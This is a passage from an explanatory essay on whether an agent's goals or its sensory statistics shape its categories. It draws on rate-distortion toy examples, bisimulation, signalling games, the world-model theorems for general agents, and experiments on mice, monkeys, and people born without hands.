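| Each item separate | 2 bits | 0 | 0.5 |

Splitting the four items into {0, 1} and {5, 6} gives the least squared error of any two-category split. But this split is useless for foraging because each category contains one edible and one poisonous item, so eating gains nothing on average. Splitting them into {0, 5} and {1, 6} gives the greatest payoff but describes the input almost as badly as having no categories. Uneven splits, with one item in one category and three in the other, are never best by either measure.

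The best number of categories depends on β. If d is squared error and each item must belong to exactly one category, a single category is best while β is below 0.16. Between 0.16 and 4, the best categories are {0, 1} and {5, 6}, and above 4 each of the four items should have its own category. If d is lost reward, a single category is best until β reaches 2, and above that the forager should group items by edibility. A third category never helps the forager, however large β becomes, because two already give it the greatest possible reward.

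A learner with two categories can also try to reduce both errors at once by minimising squared error plus w times the lost reward. This sum is 0.25 + 0.5w for the sensory grouping and 6.25 for the edibility grouping, so the learner switches to edibility when w exceeds 12. If the items looked twice as far apart, at 0, 2, 10 and 12, it would switch only when w exceeded 48. Reward therefore needs more weight to change the categories when the differences that don't matter to the forager are more conspicuous.

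### Adding capacity and adding goals

The conflict disappears if the learner has room for four categories, because keeping every item separate reduces the squared error to 0 and also allows the full payoff of 0.5.

But adding those last two categories improves a predictive learner only slightly, because two categories already remove 96% of the squared error that a single category leaves. The remaining 4% includes the whole difference between edible and poisonous items, so a model can predict its input very well and still lack the one distinction that a forager needs. The reward-trained forager would get no more reward from dividing items more finely. Extra capacity therefore allows the two learners to form the same categories, but doesn't ensure that they will.

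The forager now gets a second task, which is to store each item on one of two shelves. Items 0 and 1 keep only on the dry shelf, and items 5 and 6 keep only on the damp one. The reward is 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. Any two of the four items now differ in edibility, storage, or both. The forager needs all four categories to get the full reward from both tasks, so its goals now require every distinction on the sensory scale.

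If the forager still has only two categories, it can do well at only one of the tasks. Grouping by edibility earns 0.5 per item when the forager eats and nothing on average when it stores. The sensory grouping earns nothing when it eats and 1 when it stores. If a share q of all decisions concern food, the average payoff is 0.5q for grouping by edibility and 1 − q for the sensory grouping. The two are equal when q is two thirds. A forager that eats more often than that should still group by edibility, even though it has a second goal.

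Designers of artificial agents face the same limit. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) argues that a designer can seldom choose how much error to accept, and instead has to minimize error for an agent that can acquire and retain only a certain number of bits. In *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent uses rate–distortion theory to choose a simplified version of its decision problem, then tries to learn that version.

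### Situations with the same consequences

In the four-item example, a choice is rewarded immediately and has no later effects. Most behaviour has later effects, so two situations with the same immediate rewards may still need different responses. Bisimulation is a standard way to decide which situations an agent can safely merge. Two states are bisimilar if every action has the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states.

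The definition refers to itself, but for a finite problem one can apply it step by step. The first step groups all states that have the same rewards for the same actions. Each later step splits any group whose members lead to different groups under the same action, until no group needs splitting. An agent that knows only which of the final groups its state is in can do as well as one that knows the exact state. In the four-item example with eating as the only task, the next item is a random draw whatever the forager does. Items 0 and 5 therefore have the same successors as well as the same rewards, so bisimulation merges them even though they look very different.

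Suppose a lizard gets a reward of 1 when its temperature is right and 0 when it is too cold or too hot. It can move into the sun or into the shade. Being too cold and being too hot give the same reward, but moving into the sun corrects only the first, so bisimulation puts them in different categories.

Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup turned this idea into a distance in 2004. When each action has one certain result, a simple version is

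d(s, t) = max over actions of [ |r(s) − r(t)| + γ d(s′, t′) ],

where r(s) and r(t) are the rewards of the action in states s and t, s′ and t′ are the states that follow, and γ discounts later differences. If the lizard has one move left and γ is 0.9, its final state will be either right or wrong, a difference of 1. The distance between too cold and too hot is then 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The distance between items 0 and 5 is 0, and between 0 and 1 it is 2, because eating them pays 1 and −1. On this measure, two states are similar if acting in them has similar consequences, whatever they look like.

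This distance describes an arrangement of internal states that would reflect the consequences of action. Training on reward doesn't force a network to adopt that arrangement, but researchers can add the distance to the training objective if they want it. The distance is stricter than many agents need, because it counts every action, including bad ones. If eating item 6 carried a penalty of 2 instead of 1, bisimulation would separate it from item 1, although a sensible forager refuses both. Merging them would save capacity, but a forager forced to eat one of the two couldn't tell which was less harmful.

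Value equivalence applies a similar test to world models. Christopher Grimm and colleagues introduced it in 2020. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if both give the same result for

r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′),

for every policy and every value function v in some chosen set. The sum is the average value of the states that may follow.

Suppose a patch of ground contains items 0 and 1 in equal numbers, but a model predicts items 5 and 1 in equal numbers. If a value function gives 1 to edible items and 0 to poisonous ones, its average is 0.5 in both the patch and the model. The model is wrong about what the forager will see, but the error makes no difference to foraging. If another value function gives 1 to items that keep on the dry shelf and 0 to the rest, its average is 1 in the patch but only 0.5 in the model, which rules the model out. Each additional value function can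 rule out more models, and only an exact model of the environment gives the right averages for every policy and every value function.

DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and video games, used a model trained to predict rewards, the value of positions and good moves. The model did not have to predict what the board or screen would look like. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise holds that an agent's world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment. How much it can leave out depends on how many tasks the agent must use it for.

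### Signalling games and payoffs

Evolution can produce categories that suit an animal's payoffs without any calculation of this sort. The linguist Gerhard Jäger studied how this might happen with signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. In the version that Jäger describes in *Convex Meanings and Evolutionary Stability*, a sender sees a point in some space and sends one of a few signals. The receiver sees only the signal and has to guess the point. Both gain more the closer the guess is:

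u = Σ p(m) × sim(m, R(S(m))).

Here p(m) is how often point m occurs, S(m) is the signal for it, R turns the signal into a guess, and sim measures how similar the guess is to the point. Each signal stands for a category, since the sender uses it for several points.

To see how categories settle, suppose the points are 0, 1, 5 and 6, there are two signals, and payoffs fall with the squared distance between the point and the receiver's guess. A sender might begin by using one signal for 0 and the other for 1, 5 and 6. The receiver's best guesses are then 0 and 4. But 1 is closer to 0 than to 4, so the sender does better by moving 1 to the first signal. The categories are now {0, 1} and {5, 6}, with best guesses of 0.5 and 5.5. Every point is closer to its own category's guess than to the other, so neither player can gain by changing.

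In general, the sender does best by assigning each point to the nearest guess. The resulting categories are convex, meaning that if two points are in a category, so is every point on the straight line between them. *The evolution of convex categories* (Jäger, 2007) showed that evolution leads to convex categories under very general assumptions. *Voronoi Languages* (Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel, 2009) also found convex categories in the equilibria of games with infinitely many points and finitely many signals.

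Jäger's result explains some patterns in how languages might divide up colours. One of his examples has four common colours, with blue and green the most similar pair, followed by red and yellow. With two signals, the only evolutionarily stable division groups red with yellow and green with blue. With three signals, two divisions are stable, but in a simulation of 20,000 generations the population spent 18,847 in the one that merged green with blue and kept red and yellow apart. Jäger chose the similarities and frequencies himself, so the example shows how such a pattern could arise, but not that colour words arose that way.

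In these games the players gain by guessing a point that is close to the real one, so a more accurate description earns a higher payoff. O'Connor (2014) points out in *Evolving Perceptual Categories* that this is only an assumption about the payoffs. She applies the game to a single organism, with the state of the world as the point, perception as the signal and behaviour as the response. The mathematics uses only the payoff for each action in each state. If every action has the same payoff in two states, they count as the same point in the game, however different they are physically.

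In the foraging example, {0, 5} and {1, 6} are not convex on the sensory scale, because 1 lies between 0 and 5. But if we arrange the items by payoff, 0 and 5 share one position and 1 and 6 share another, so both categories are convex. O'Connor concludes that evolved categories should follow similarity of payoff, and will follow physical similarity only when the two match.

She expects the categories that suit an animal's goals to agree often with those that suit its sensory input. A vervet monkey should react the same way to a leopard 20 feet away as to one 21 feet away, because such similar situations call for the same action. But very different things may also call for the same action. If one escape route works against both leopards and human hunters, a monkey has no need to tell them apart. Colour vision shows this pattern too. Surfaces that reflect light in nearly the same way look alike,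 but so do some surfaces that reflect it quite differently.

O'Connor's argument is about which categories are stable in a model. She reports Elliott Wagner's finding that non-convex categories can also persist in some of these games, although they are less likely when there are many states. Her argument also assumes limits on capacity similar to those in rate–distortion theory. If the sender had a free signal for every state, it would have no reason to merge any two states, even if their payoffs were identical.

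### Useful perception and accurate perception

The psychologist Donald Hoffman draws a stronger conclusion from evolutionary games. He argues that natural selection favours perceptions that misrepresent the world, and doesn't just allow perception to simplify it. He compares perception to a computer desktop, where a file's icon helps the user open and move the file but doesn't resemble anything inside the machine.

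One reason is that perceiving exact detail takes time and energy. *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) describes a game in which agents choose among three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. An agent that chooses first and sees the exact amounts gets 75.5 units on average. By the paper's formulas, an agent that chooses first but sees only green for territories with more than 58 units and red for the others gets 69.7, while a blind choice would get 50.5. One bit of information about each territory therefore provides about three quarters of the benefit that perfect sight has over a blind choice. If perfect sight uses more than 6 units' worth of time and energy, the simpler system does better.

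This is a good argument for coarse perception, but the simple agent doesn't misrepresent anything, since every territory it sees as green has more food than every territory it sees as red. The case for misrepresentation depends on payoffs that rise and then fall. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, illustrate this with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog can have only two percepts, it does best when very fresh and very salty pools look alike and moderately salty ones look different. Its perception then tracks how good a pool is for eggs rather than how salty it is.

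Hoffman's claim in *The Interface Theory of Perception* is about accurate and useful perceptions "of equal complexity". This condition matters because it fixes the capacity. A frog with enough percepts to recognise every degree of saltiness could also learn which degrees suit its eggs, just as a forager with four categories can both describe its items and choose the right ones.

Berke and colleagues reply that animals have many goals. If the same frog also eats insect larvae that live in fresh water, it will go hungry unless it can tell fresh pools from salty ones. They tested this in simulations based on those of Hoffman and his colleagues. Eleven resources had a natural order, and each simulated agent saw every resource as either red or green. A perceptual system counted as veridical if all the red resources came before all the green ones in that order, or the other way round. An agent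 knew its current task and could adapt its behaviour to it, but it could not change how the resources looked.

Each simulation began with 1,000 agents with random perceptual systems, about 99% of them not veridical. In each generation, agents made 100 choices and had offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 1,500 generations, a veridical system was the most common one in this share of the simulations:

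| Number of possible tasks | Simulations in which a veridical system dominated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

The variety of tasks mattered as well as their number. With two tasks, veridical systems dominated in every simulation where the tasks' payoffs overlapped by about 10%, and in 91% of simulations where they overlapped by about half.

The simulations refute the idea that selection for usefulness must lead to distorted perception, but they are not enough to establish Berke and colleagues' conclusion that people see the world as it is. A veridical agent in these simulations had information only about whether a resource was in the lower or upper part of the range. Berke and colleagues also present their argument as conditional on perception staying fixed when goals change, which they acknowledge psychologists dispute.

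The payoffs also have to be smooth, meaning that neighbouring resources usually have similar payoffs. The payoffs in the four-item example are not smooth, because edible and poisonous items alternate along the scale. Berke and colleagues would expect veridical systems to have no advantage if many tasks had payoffs this irregular.

Giulio Dalla Riva has since worked out a mathematical theory of this effect. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, measures how far an animal's tasks separate two states, w₁ and w₂, by

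σ²(w₁, w₂) = E[(f(w₁) − f(w₂))²],

where f(w) is the value of state w in a particular task and E is the average over tasks, weighted by how common or important they are. If σ² is 0, an animal can merge the two states without any loss. If it is greater than 0, merging them causes errors in at least some tasks. So an animal can avoid all such errors only if it has at least as many percepts as there are groups of states that its tasks separate. With fewer percepts, the best categories tend to merge states that have a small σ² or are rare, since mistakes about rare states add little to the average error.

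This explains when goals lead to the same categories as the input. Suppose each item's value in a task is its position on the sensory scale multiplied by c, a random number with mean 0 and variance 1 that changes from task to task. Then σ² is the squared distance between two items on the scale. With two percepts, the best groups are again {0, 1} and {5, 6}, and their average error over tasks is 0.25, the same as the squared error in the first table. For a learner with this mixture of goals, estimating values and reconstructing the input are the same problem. If eating is the only task, however, σ² is 0 for items 0 and 5, and the best grouping is by edibility.

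Even a single goal can require more accuracy than Hoffman's examples suggest. Dalla Riva cites Barton Anderson's 2015 objection that an animal keeping itself in balance has to know in which direction it is off. If the lizard perceived only "bad temperature", its percept would match its current payoff perfectly, but the lizard could not tell from it whether to move into the sun or the shade.

### What an agent with many goals must know

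If an agent can achieve enough different goals, its behaviour contains a model of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved this in *General agents contain world models* for environments with finitely many states and constant chances of moving between them, where the agent can see the full state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. The agent receives a goal and follows a fixed rule for choosing actions. Goals can be sequences, such as reaching one state and then another, or alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

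The proof works by offering the agent alternatives and observing what it chooses. Suppose pulling a lever lights a lamp with an unknown probability, and the agent has to pull it 20 times. Before it starts, it commits to one of two goals, that the lamp will light at most k times or that it will light more than k times. If the true probability is 0.3, a competent agent should choose "more than 5" when k is 5 and "at most 6" when k is 6. An observer who sees the choice change between these values can estimate the probability at about 6 in 20 without looking inside the agent.

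Richens and colleagues prove that their method can recover the probability P of each transition with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If an agent does as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps, the error for a transition with probability 0.5 is at most 0.1. If the agent reaches only half the best possible success rate, the limit rises to 0.14. For a transition with probability 0.01, the limit is about 0.02 even for an ideal agent. That is twice the transition's probability, so an agent can be competent without knowing much about rare events.

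The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of an action. Richens and colleagues show that nobody could recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent were ideal, because it only has to know which action is best. The forager that eats or refuses each item is one such agent.

The formal guarantee requires an agent to be competent at every goal in a set, and few real agents are. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that did well on average but failed completely at some goals. Their method still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, choose partly at random, or can achieve fewer goals.

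These results support the claim that broad goals require broad knowledge, but they don't show that an agent groups things as a predictive model does. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can already tell all states apart, and they recover the world model from the agent's choices, not its internal activity. Two agents that make the same choices therefore yield the same world model, even if their internal similarity structures differ.

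For example, suppose agent A represents the four items internally by the numbers 0, 1, 5 and 6, in the same order as on the sensory scale. Agent B exchanges the numbers for items 1 and 5:

| Item | Edible? | Number in agent A | Number in agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | no | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | yes | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | no | 6 | 6 |

Both agents represent all four items distinctly, so both can eat, store and predict equally well if their later processing is flexible enough. But the nearest neighbour of item 0 is item 1 in agent A and item 5 in agent B. The nearest neighbours of the other three items also differ, so nearest-neighbour alignment between the agents is 0. Dalla Riva's theory also allows such differences, because its errors depend on which states share a percept, not on how similar the percepts are.

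Learning may remove some of this freedom in practice. An agent that has to act on new items benefits from representing them close to known items that call for the same action. Noise has a similar effect, since a small internal disturbance may make agent A confuse an edible item with a poisonous one, but is more likely to make agent B confuse two edible ones. However, the theorem doesn't include these assumptions about how the agent learns and what can go wrong.

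### How many goals and how much capacity

A few goals can be enough to separate everything a learner senses, provided they are different enough. Each yes-or-no goal can divide the items in two, so two goals can separate four items and ten can separate 1,024. Likewise, in Berke and colleagues' simulations, two dissimilar tasks have as much effect as hundreds of similar ones. But a learner needs 10 bits per item to keep 1,024 equally common items apart, compared with 1 bit if it has only one of those goals. New goals can therefore create a conflict by requiring more capacity than the learner has, even if it had enough before.

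A learner with enough capacity for every distinction its goals require doesn't have to sacrifice one goal for another. If those goals require it to distinguish everything that varies in the input, it has to keep the same distinctions as a perfect predictive model. But the input usually varies in many more ways than any set of goals requires a learner to distinguish, so a predictive model may need much more capacity than an agent before it can make the same useful distinction.

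Suppose the four items can appear against eight equally common backgrounds, and the backgrounds look far more different from each other than the items do. A model trained to reduce squared error will use its first three bits to identify the background and its fourth to separate items 0 and 1 from items 5 and 6. It needs a fifth bit to distinguish edible items from poisonous ones, whereas the forager trained on reward can do so with a single bit.

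## Whether different tasks or bodies give animals and people different categories

An animal's visual cortex can represent far more distinctions than a forager with only a few bits. The cortex might learn most of the regularities in what the animal sees, useful or not, while other parts of the brain pick out those that lead to food. Or reward might change which things the visual cortex itself represents as similar. Experimenters can test these possibilities by comparing animals that see the same things but have different reasons to tell them apart.

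### Mice that ran for water and mice that only ran

When an animal learns to sort pictures for a reward, neurons in its visual cortex often get better at distinguishing those pictures. This change could come from the task or from the many hours the animal spends looking at the pictures, though researchers have usually credited the task. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by giving some mice the same amount of viewing time without the task.

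Each mouse ran on a floating ball with its head fixed, while three screens around it showed corridors 4 metres long. One corridor had leaves on its walls and the other had circles, both cut from large photographs. Some mice saw rocks and bricks instead. A sound played at a random point in every corridor. After the sound, mice in the task group could get water, but only in one of the two corridors. After about two weeks, they licked in anticipation much more in that corridor than in the other.

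A second group of mice ran through the same corridors and heard the same sounds, but never got water there and was not kept thirsty. A third group saw only striped gratings. Any mouse that ran faster than 6 centimetres per second moved down the corridor at a fixed 60 centimetres per second, so the view moved at the same speed for fast and slow runners. The task mice stopped to drink, but the researchers left those moments out of the analysis.

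They recorded from between about 20,000 and 90,000 neurons at a time, in the primary visual cortex and the visual areas around it. For each neuron they calculated

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ((σ₁ + σ₂)/2),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are its average activity in the two corridors, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. A neuron that averages 3 units among leaves and 2 among circles, with a standard deviation of 2 in both, has a d′ of 0.5. The researchers counted a neuron as selective if its d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction.

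After two weeks, many more neurons were selective in the medial visual areas, which lie towards the midline of the brain. The increase was similar whether or not the mice had worked for water, and it did not occur in the mice that had seen gratings. The overall share of selective neurons in the primary visual cortex changed little.

The same thing happened with a finer distinction. The researchers added a corridor that showed a different part of the leaf photograph and where mice never got water. The task mice licked there at first but stopped after more training. In mice new to the corridors, neural activity was similar in the two leaf corridors. Training made it more distinct, even in the unrewarded group, which got no water in either corridor.

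Reward made a clear difference only in the anterior visual areas. Some neurons there became active when a mouse trained on the task was in the rewarded corridor and fell quiet when the water arrived. Their activity began to rise several seconds before the first lick, so it was not simply a response to licking. At first they also responded in the second leaf corridor, and more strongly on runs when the mouse licked. Once the mice had learned that this corridor had no reward, the response there was suppressed. These neurons therefore grouped corridors by whether the mouse expected water there.

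Mice also learned faster if they had already seen the textures without reward, as Barlow's 1961 theory would predict. Zhong's group trained 23 new mice on a simpler version of the task. Eleven had first run through the textured corridors for ten days without reward, seven had run past gratings, and five had done neither. On the first day they had to lick for water, the mice that knew the textures already told the corridors apart, and the others did not. One mouse that knew the textures stopped licking in the wrong corridor after about ten runs. By the fifth day all three groups did well.

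Zhong concludes in *Distinct streams for supervised and unsupervised learning in the visual cortex* that most learning is unsupervised. This conclusion fits the brain areas and task studied, but the task was an easy case for the sensory-statistics view. Leaves and circles look different, and neural activity separated their textures even in mice that had never seen the corridors. The task therefore rewarded a distinction that the sensory input already favoured. The unrewarded mice also moved the corridor by running, so the experiment removed the reward but not the action.

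### The same distinctions at different distances

Two groups of mice can have the same number of selective neurons and still differ in which experiences their neurons represent as similar. Suppose neural activity varies with both the pattern on the wall and how alert the mouse is. The distances below are invented.

| | Leaf to circle | Alert to drowsy | Nearest neighbour of an alert run past leaves |
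|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse A | 2 | 4 | alert run past circles |
| Mouse B | 4 | 2 | drowsy run past leaves |

In both mice, neural activity is enough to tell leaves from circles perfectly. But only mouse B has more similar activity on two runs past leaves than on a run past leaves and a run past circles.

Madrid Carvajal and colleagues looked for a difference of this kind in Zhong's recordings (*How reward and experience shape neural population dynamics in mouse visual cortex*, 2026). They broke down the neural activity of three mice from each group into components. Each component is a set of neurons whose activity rises and falls together, with a time course within a run and a strength on each run. After learning, about three components were enough to describe the activity in the rewarded mice, compared with about four in the unrewarded mice. The first two components accounted for 90% of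 the explained variation in the rewarded mice and 79% in the unrewarded ones.

The leading components also distinguished leaves from circles strongly in the rewarded mice, while only the minor components did in the unrewarded mice. Reward may therefore leave the visual cortex with the same distinctions but make the useful one larger relative to the rest, as in mouse B. If so, Zhong's selectivity counts would not show a change that RSA or nearest-neighbour alignment could detect.

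This evidence is preliminary. The paper is on a project website, apparently without peer review. Its test statistics imply six values per group, presumably two time windows from each of three mice. Windows from the same mouse are not independent, and with one value per mouse, the same test could not have given a p-value below 0.1, however large the difference. The rewarded mice were also thirsty and may have been preparing to lick. Madrid Carvajal and colleagues corrected for running speed but acknowledge that other movements or differences in arousal could have contributed.

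### Boundaries that exist only in the task

In 2006, David Freedman and John Assad published a harder test of the sensory-statistics view, using a category boundary that nothing in the stimuli suggested. They trained monkeys to sort moving patterns, whose directions spanned the full circle, into two categories, then retrained them to sort the same patterns into two new ones.

If the first boundary cuts the circle at 0 and 180 degrees, movements at 170 and 190 degrees belong to different categories even though they look nearly the same, while movements at 10 and 170 degrees belong together. A new boundary at 90 and 270 degrees puts 170 and 190 in the same category and separates 10 from 170. A learner that only watched the patterns would have no reason to prefer either division.

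Freedman and Assad recorded from the lateral intraparietal area, which is involved in attention, decisions and planning eye movements. Neurons there responded according to a movement's category, and their responses shifted to the new categories after retraining. The middle temporal area is important for processing motion and sends signals to the lateral intraparietal area (Swaminathan and Freedman, 2012). Its neurons responded strongly to particular directions but carried little information about category.

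This is the clearest evidence so far that a goal can change which stimuli a brain represents as similar. The monkeys' bodies, their inherited brain structure, and the patterns they saw were the same before and after retraining. The tasks differed only in which way of sorting the patterns earned a reward and in the feedback the monkeys received.

The effects of training on parietal neurons seem to outlast the task, which weakens the objection that these neurons were preparing a response and had little to do with perception. *Low-dimensional encoding of decisions in parietal cortex reflects long-term training history* compares monkeys that did the same tasks but had learned different ones before, and reports that their parietal activity depended on that history. A defender of the sensory-statistics view can still say that activity in visual areas follows the statistics of the input, and that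 other areas then sort the results by goal.

Goltstein, Reinert and colleagues (2021), in *Mouse visual cortex areas represent perceptual and semantic features*, looked for learned categories in the visual areas. Their mice sorted striped gratings that differed in the angle and width of the stripes. The boundary between the categories was diagonal, so the mice had to use both features. In a touch-screen version, eight mice learned to sort 42 gratings, starting with the two that were furthest apart. The mice sorted newly added gratings closer to the boundary about as well the first time they saw them as after practice, so they had not just memorised the answers.

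Ten mice then learned a version in which they licked to the left for one category and to the right for the other. Goltstein's group followed 13,019 neurons across nine visual areas throughout training. When a drug silenced the visual areas on one side of the brain, the mice could no longer tell the gratings apart, so they relied on visual cortex for the task.

A neuron that responds most to steep stripes may respond more to one category than the other before the mouse has learned the categories. To allow for this, the researchers used a statistical model to separate the part of each response that depended on the stripes' angle and width from the part common to all members of a category. The postrhinal area was the only one where tuning for the category increased relative to tuning for these features. In other areas, the activity of most newly responsive neurons followed the mouse's choices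 and, to some extent, its rewards.

Even in the postrhinal area, category tuning increased only while the mice were doing the task, not when they saw gratings outside it. The neurons that gained this tuning tended to be ones whose activity had tracked the mouse's choices earlier in training. So signals about the upcoming choice could have added the category tuning while the mouse was deciding, and the task may not have permanently changed which gratings look alike to a mouse.

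The result for the postrhinal area rests on 43 neurons from six mice. The experiment compared the same mice before and after training, but had no control group that saw the gratings without having to sort them. Zhong's result makes such a group important. In the touch-screen version, the mice saw the two extremes first and never saw gratings exactly on the boundary, so the input gave some indication of where the boundary lay.

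Category learning may sometimes also affect primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual cortex. *Hierarchical Summary Statistics Encoding Across Primary Visual and Posterior Parietal Cortices* reports that after mice learned categories of movement, activity in this area represented directions as closer to the centre of the category than they were. This is the distortion one would expect if the task had changed perceived similarity, and it rules out the claim that early areas always learn only from the input.

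### Wishful seeing

Most of these experiments still found the largest effects of reward some way from the eye. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, offers a possible reason. He argues that perception would tend towards wishful thinking if it learned directly from reward. For example, an animal that finds ocean views rewarding could get more reward by learning to see whatever is in front of it as an ocean view.

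Learning from prediction errors avoids this, because an animal that mistakes a car park for the sea will be wrong about what it sees next. Prediction errors are also more informative than a reward, which is a single number, because they show which parts of the image the animal got wrong and how. Byrnes compares prediction errors to a teacher's comments on an essay, and a reward to a low mark without comments. Artificial networks also provide some support for predictive learning in mice. According to *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, the most accurate model of the mouse visual system is a network trained by contrastive learning, without labels or rewards.

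A critic of Byrnes's argument pointed out that DeepMind's Atari-playing agent learned to see from rewards alone. The game score trained the whole network, including the layers that processed the screen, yet the agent didn't hallucinate high scores. Byrnes answered that the score came from the game, which the network could not influence by misreading the screen. Many human rewards have no such independent source. A school report full of top marks is pleasant only because the reader's cortex has understood it. If reward also trained that part of the cortex, that part could learn to read every report as good.

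Similarly, a forager rewarded when food reaches its stomach will soon learn that some mushrooms are poisonous, but one rewarded for recognising edible mushrooms could get the most reward by seeing them everywhere. Byrnes's argument therefore applies to rewards that depend on the learner's own perception, and gives no reason to expect external rewards to distort that perception.

Another objection is that experts' goals do seem to shape their perception. Beth Crandall interviewed nurses who cared for premature babies and could often tell that a baby had an infection before the tests did. At first they could only call this intuition. When Crandall asked about particular cases, they described patterns of small signs, almost half of which were not in the medical literature. For example, a baby that usually cries when lifted to be weighed may one day stay quiet. The nurses had apparently learned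 to see differently because of what mattered in their work.

Byrnes replied that reward can do this through attention. Reward trains the frontal lobe, which directs the eyes and attention to where useful information is likely to be. The visual areas still learn by prediction, but they learn faster about whatever the animal attends to, and so become especially good at recognising valuable patterns.

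Suppose mushrooms vary a lot in cap colour (a variance of 9) and only a little in stem pattern (a variance of 1), and a predictive learner can keep only one of the two features. It keeps colour, because dropping the stem pattern leaves an error of 1, while dropping colour would leave an error of 9. But if attention makes errors about the stem count ten times as much, dropping the stem pattern leaves a weighted error of 10, so the learner does better to keep the stem pattern and accept the error of 9 from colour.

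This learner's error doesn't include reward, and the learner can't benefit from imagining edible mushrooms, yet its categories depend on the forager's goals. So Byrnes's argument about how reward acts on perception is a good one, but once attention is added, it no longer gives a reason to expect goals not to affect perceptual categories. Attention might also help explain Zhong's result. A bare virtual corridor has little to look at except the walls, so the rewarded and unrewarded mice may have attended to much the same things.

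Some experiments have found reward-related signals even in the primary visual cortex. Stănişor and colleagues showed monkeys dots whose colours indicated how much juice or other reward they would bring, and some neurons in this area responded according to that value. The neurons strongly affected by value were also strongly affected by attention. Byrnes takes this as evidence that the monkeys were paying more attention to the higher-value dots, and the experiment can't rule that out.

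He has since narrowed his claim to say that reward is not *directly* involved in *low-level* sensory processing, and he makes an exception for the inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area that helps to recognise objects. About a year and a half after writing the argument, he added that readers shouldn't assume he still endorsed all of it.

### Scenes grouped by how to cross them

The human visual cortex also groups scenes in ways that seem to reflect the actions they allow. An indoor swimming pool shares tiles, lamps and a ceiling with a hotel lobby, and little except water with a mountain lake, but people can swim in both the pool and the lake. Clemens Bartnik, Iris Groen and their colleagues studied whether the brain registers this similarity in what Gibson called affordances.

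*Humans and CNNs see differently* (Bartnik and Groen, 2023) describes an early version of the work, which used 231 photographs of indoor and outdoor places. Online participants marked how one could move through each place, for instance by walking, cycling, swimming or climbing, and others marked the objects, materials and general layout. Two places counted as similar in a given respect if similar proportions of people had given them the same labels.

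Similarity in ways of moving correlated only weakly with the other kinds of similarity, at 0.30 on average. The other kinds correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.61 on average. What a place contains and is made of is therefore a fairly poor predictor of how people think they could cross it.

Twelve people then looked at 90 of the photographs while their brains were scanned. In three regions that respond particularly to scenes, the similarities between brain responses matched ways of moving better than any of the other properties. By contrast, the internal states of three networks trained to classify scenes matched all the properties to some extent, but matched ways of moving least.

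The journal version, *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (2025), adds two controls. The brain responses still reflected ways of moving after the researchers accounted for objects, materials and other properties of the scenes. They also did so whatever task people had in the scanner, including one unrelated to moving through the scene, whereas the category tuning in Goltstein's mice appeared only during the task.

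Bartnik and colleagues also tested networks trained on a wider range of visual tasks. Training a network directly on labels for ways of moving brought it closer to human judgements, as did using language descriptions, but no network they tested matched people fully. The improvement from labels shows that a network with no body can learn at least part of the human grouping if the training signal includes it. The University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025) therefore goes too far in presenting the remaining gap as a general limit of AI.

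*Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* compares two parts of the human visual cortex. In the lower part, animals and inanimate things activate different areas. In the part on the outer side of the brain, the layout follows how people act with an object. Neural networks trained on unlabeled images, with a constraint that keeps connections short, reproduced the division between animals and inanimate things but not the layout based on action.

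Both studies suggest that some groupings in the brain are hard to learn from still images alone. Neither shows that acting produced these groupings, which could also come from seeing things move, hearing others talk about what they do, or inheriting a brain shaped by ancestors who walked and climbed. Bartnik's experiment compared people with networks and did not vary what people's own bodies could do.

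### People born without hands

Hands make it easier to study how body differences affect categories. One region of the human visual cortex responds to pictures of both hands and tools, although a hand looks nothing like a teapot or a comb. The region is strongly connected to the brain network that controls tool-use movements (Harvard Gazette, 2017), which suggests that it groups hands and tools because people use them together. If the grouping came from years of picking up tools by hand, people born without hands should lack it.

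Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2017), in *Sensorimotor-independent development of hands and tools selectivity in the visual cortex*, tested five people born without hands, who used tools with their feet. Four of the five showed the usual overlap in visual cortex between responses to hands and tools, and the region's connections to the rest of the brain were largely typical. The group is small, but even a few such cases show that people can have this grouping without ever having held a tool in their hands.

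The result counts against the claim that a person's own hand movements are necessary, but it leaves open several other explanations for the region's response. The participants used tools with their feet, so they could have learned what tools are for that way. That alone wouldn't explain why the region also responded to hands, which they had never used.

They had also spent their lives watching other people use tools. Hands and tools often appear together, so even a passive contrastive learner might put them in one category, like the cup and its saucer. On this explanation, the grouping comes from sensory statistics, but other people's actions created those statistics.

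Another possibility is that the grouping, or the wiring that leads to it, is inherited. Striem-Amit and colleagues favour this explanation. In a passage quoted in the *Consensus Paper* on the cerebellum and social cognition, they suggest that the overlap evolved because processing hands and tools as parts of one system is an advantage. Tools such as toothbrushes are probably too recent for natural selection to have prepared people for them specifically. But it could have produced connections between this part of the visual cortex and the areas that control grasping, so that this part comes to process anything people learn to grasp and use.

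### Lifetime experience and inheritance

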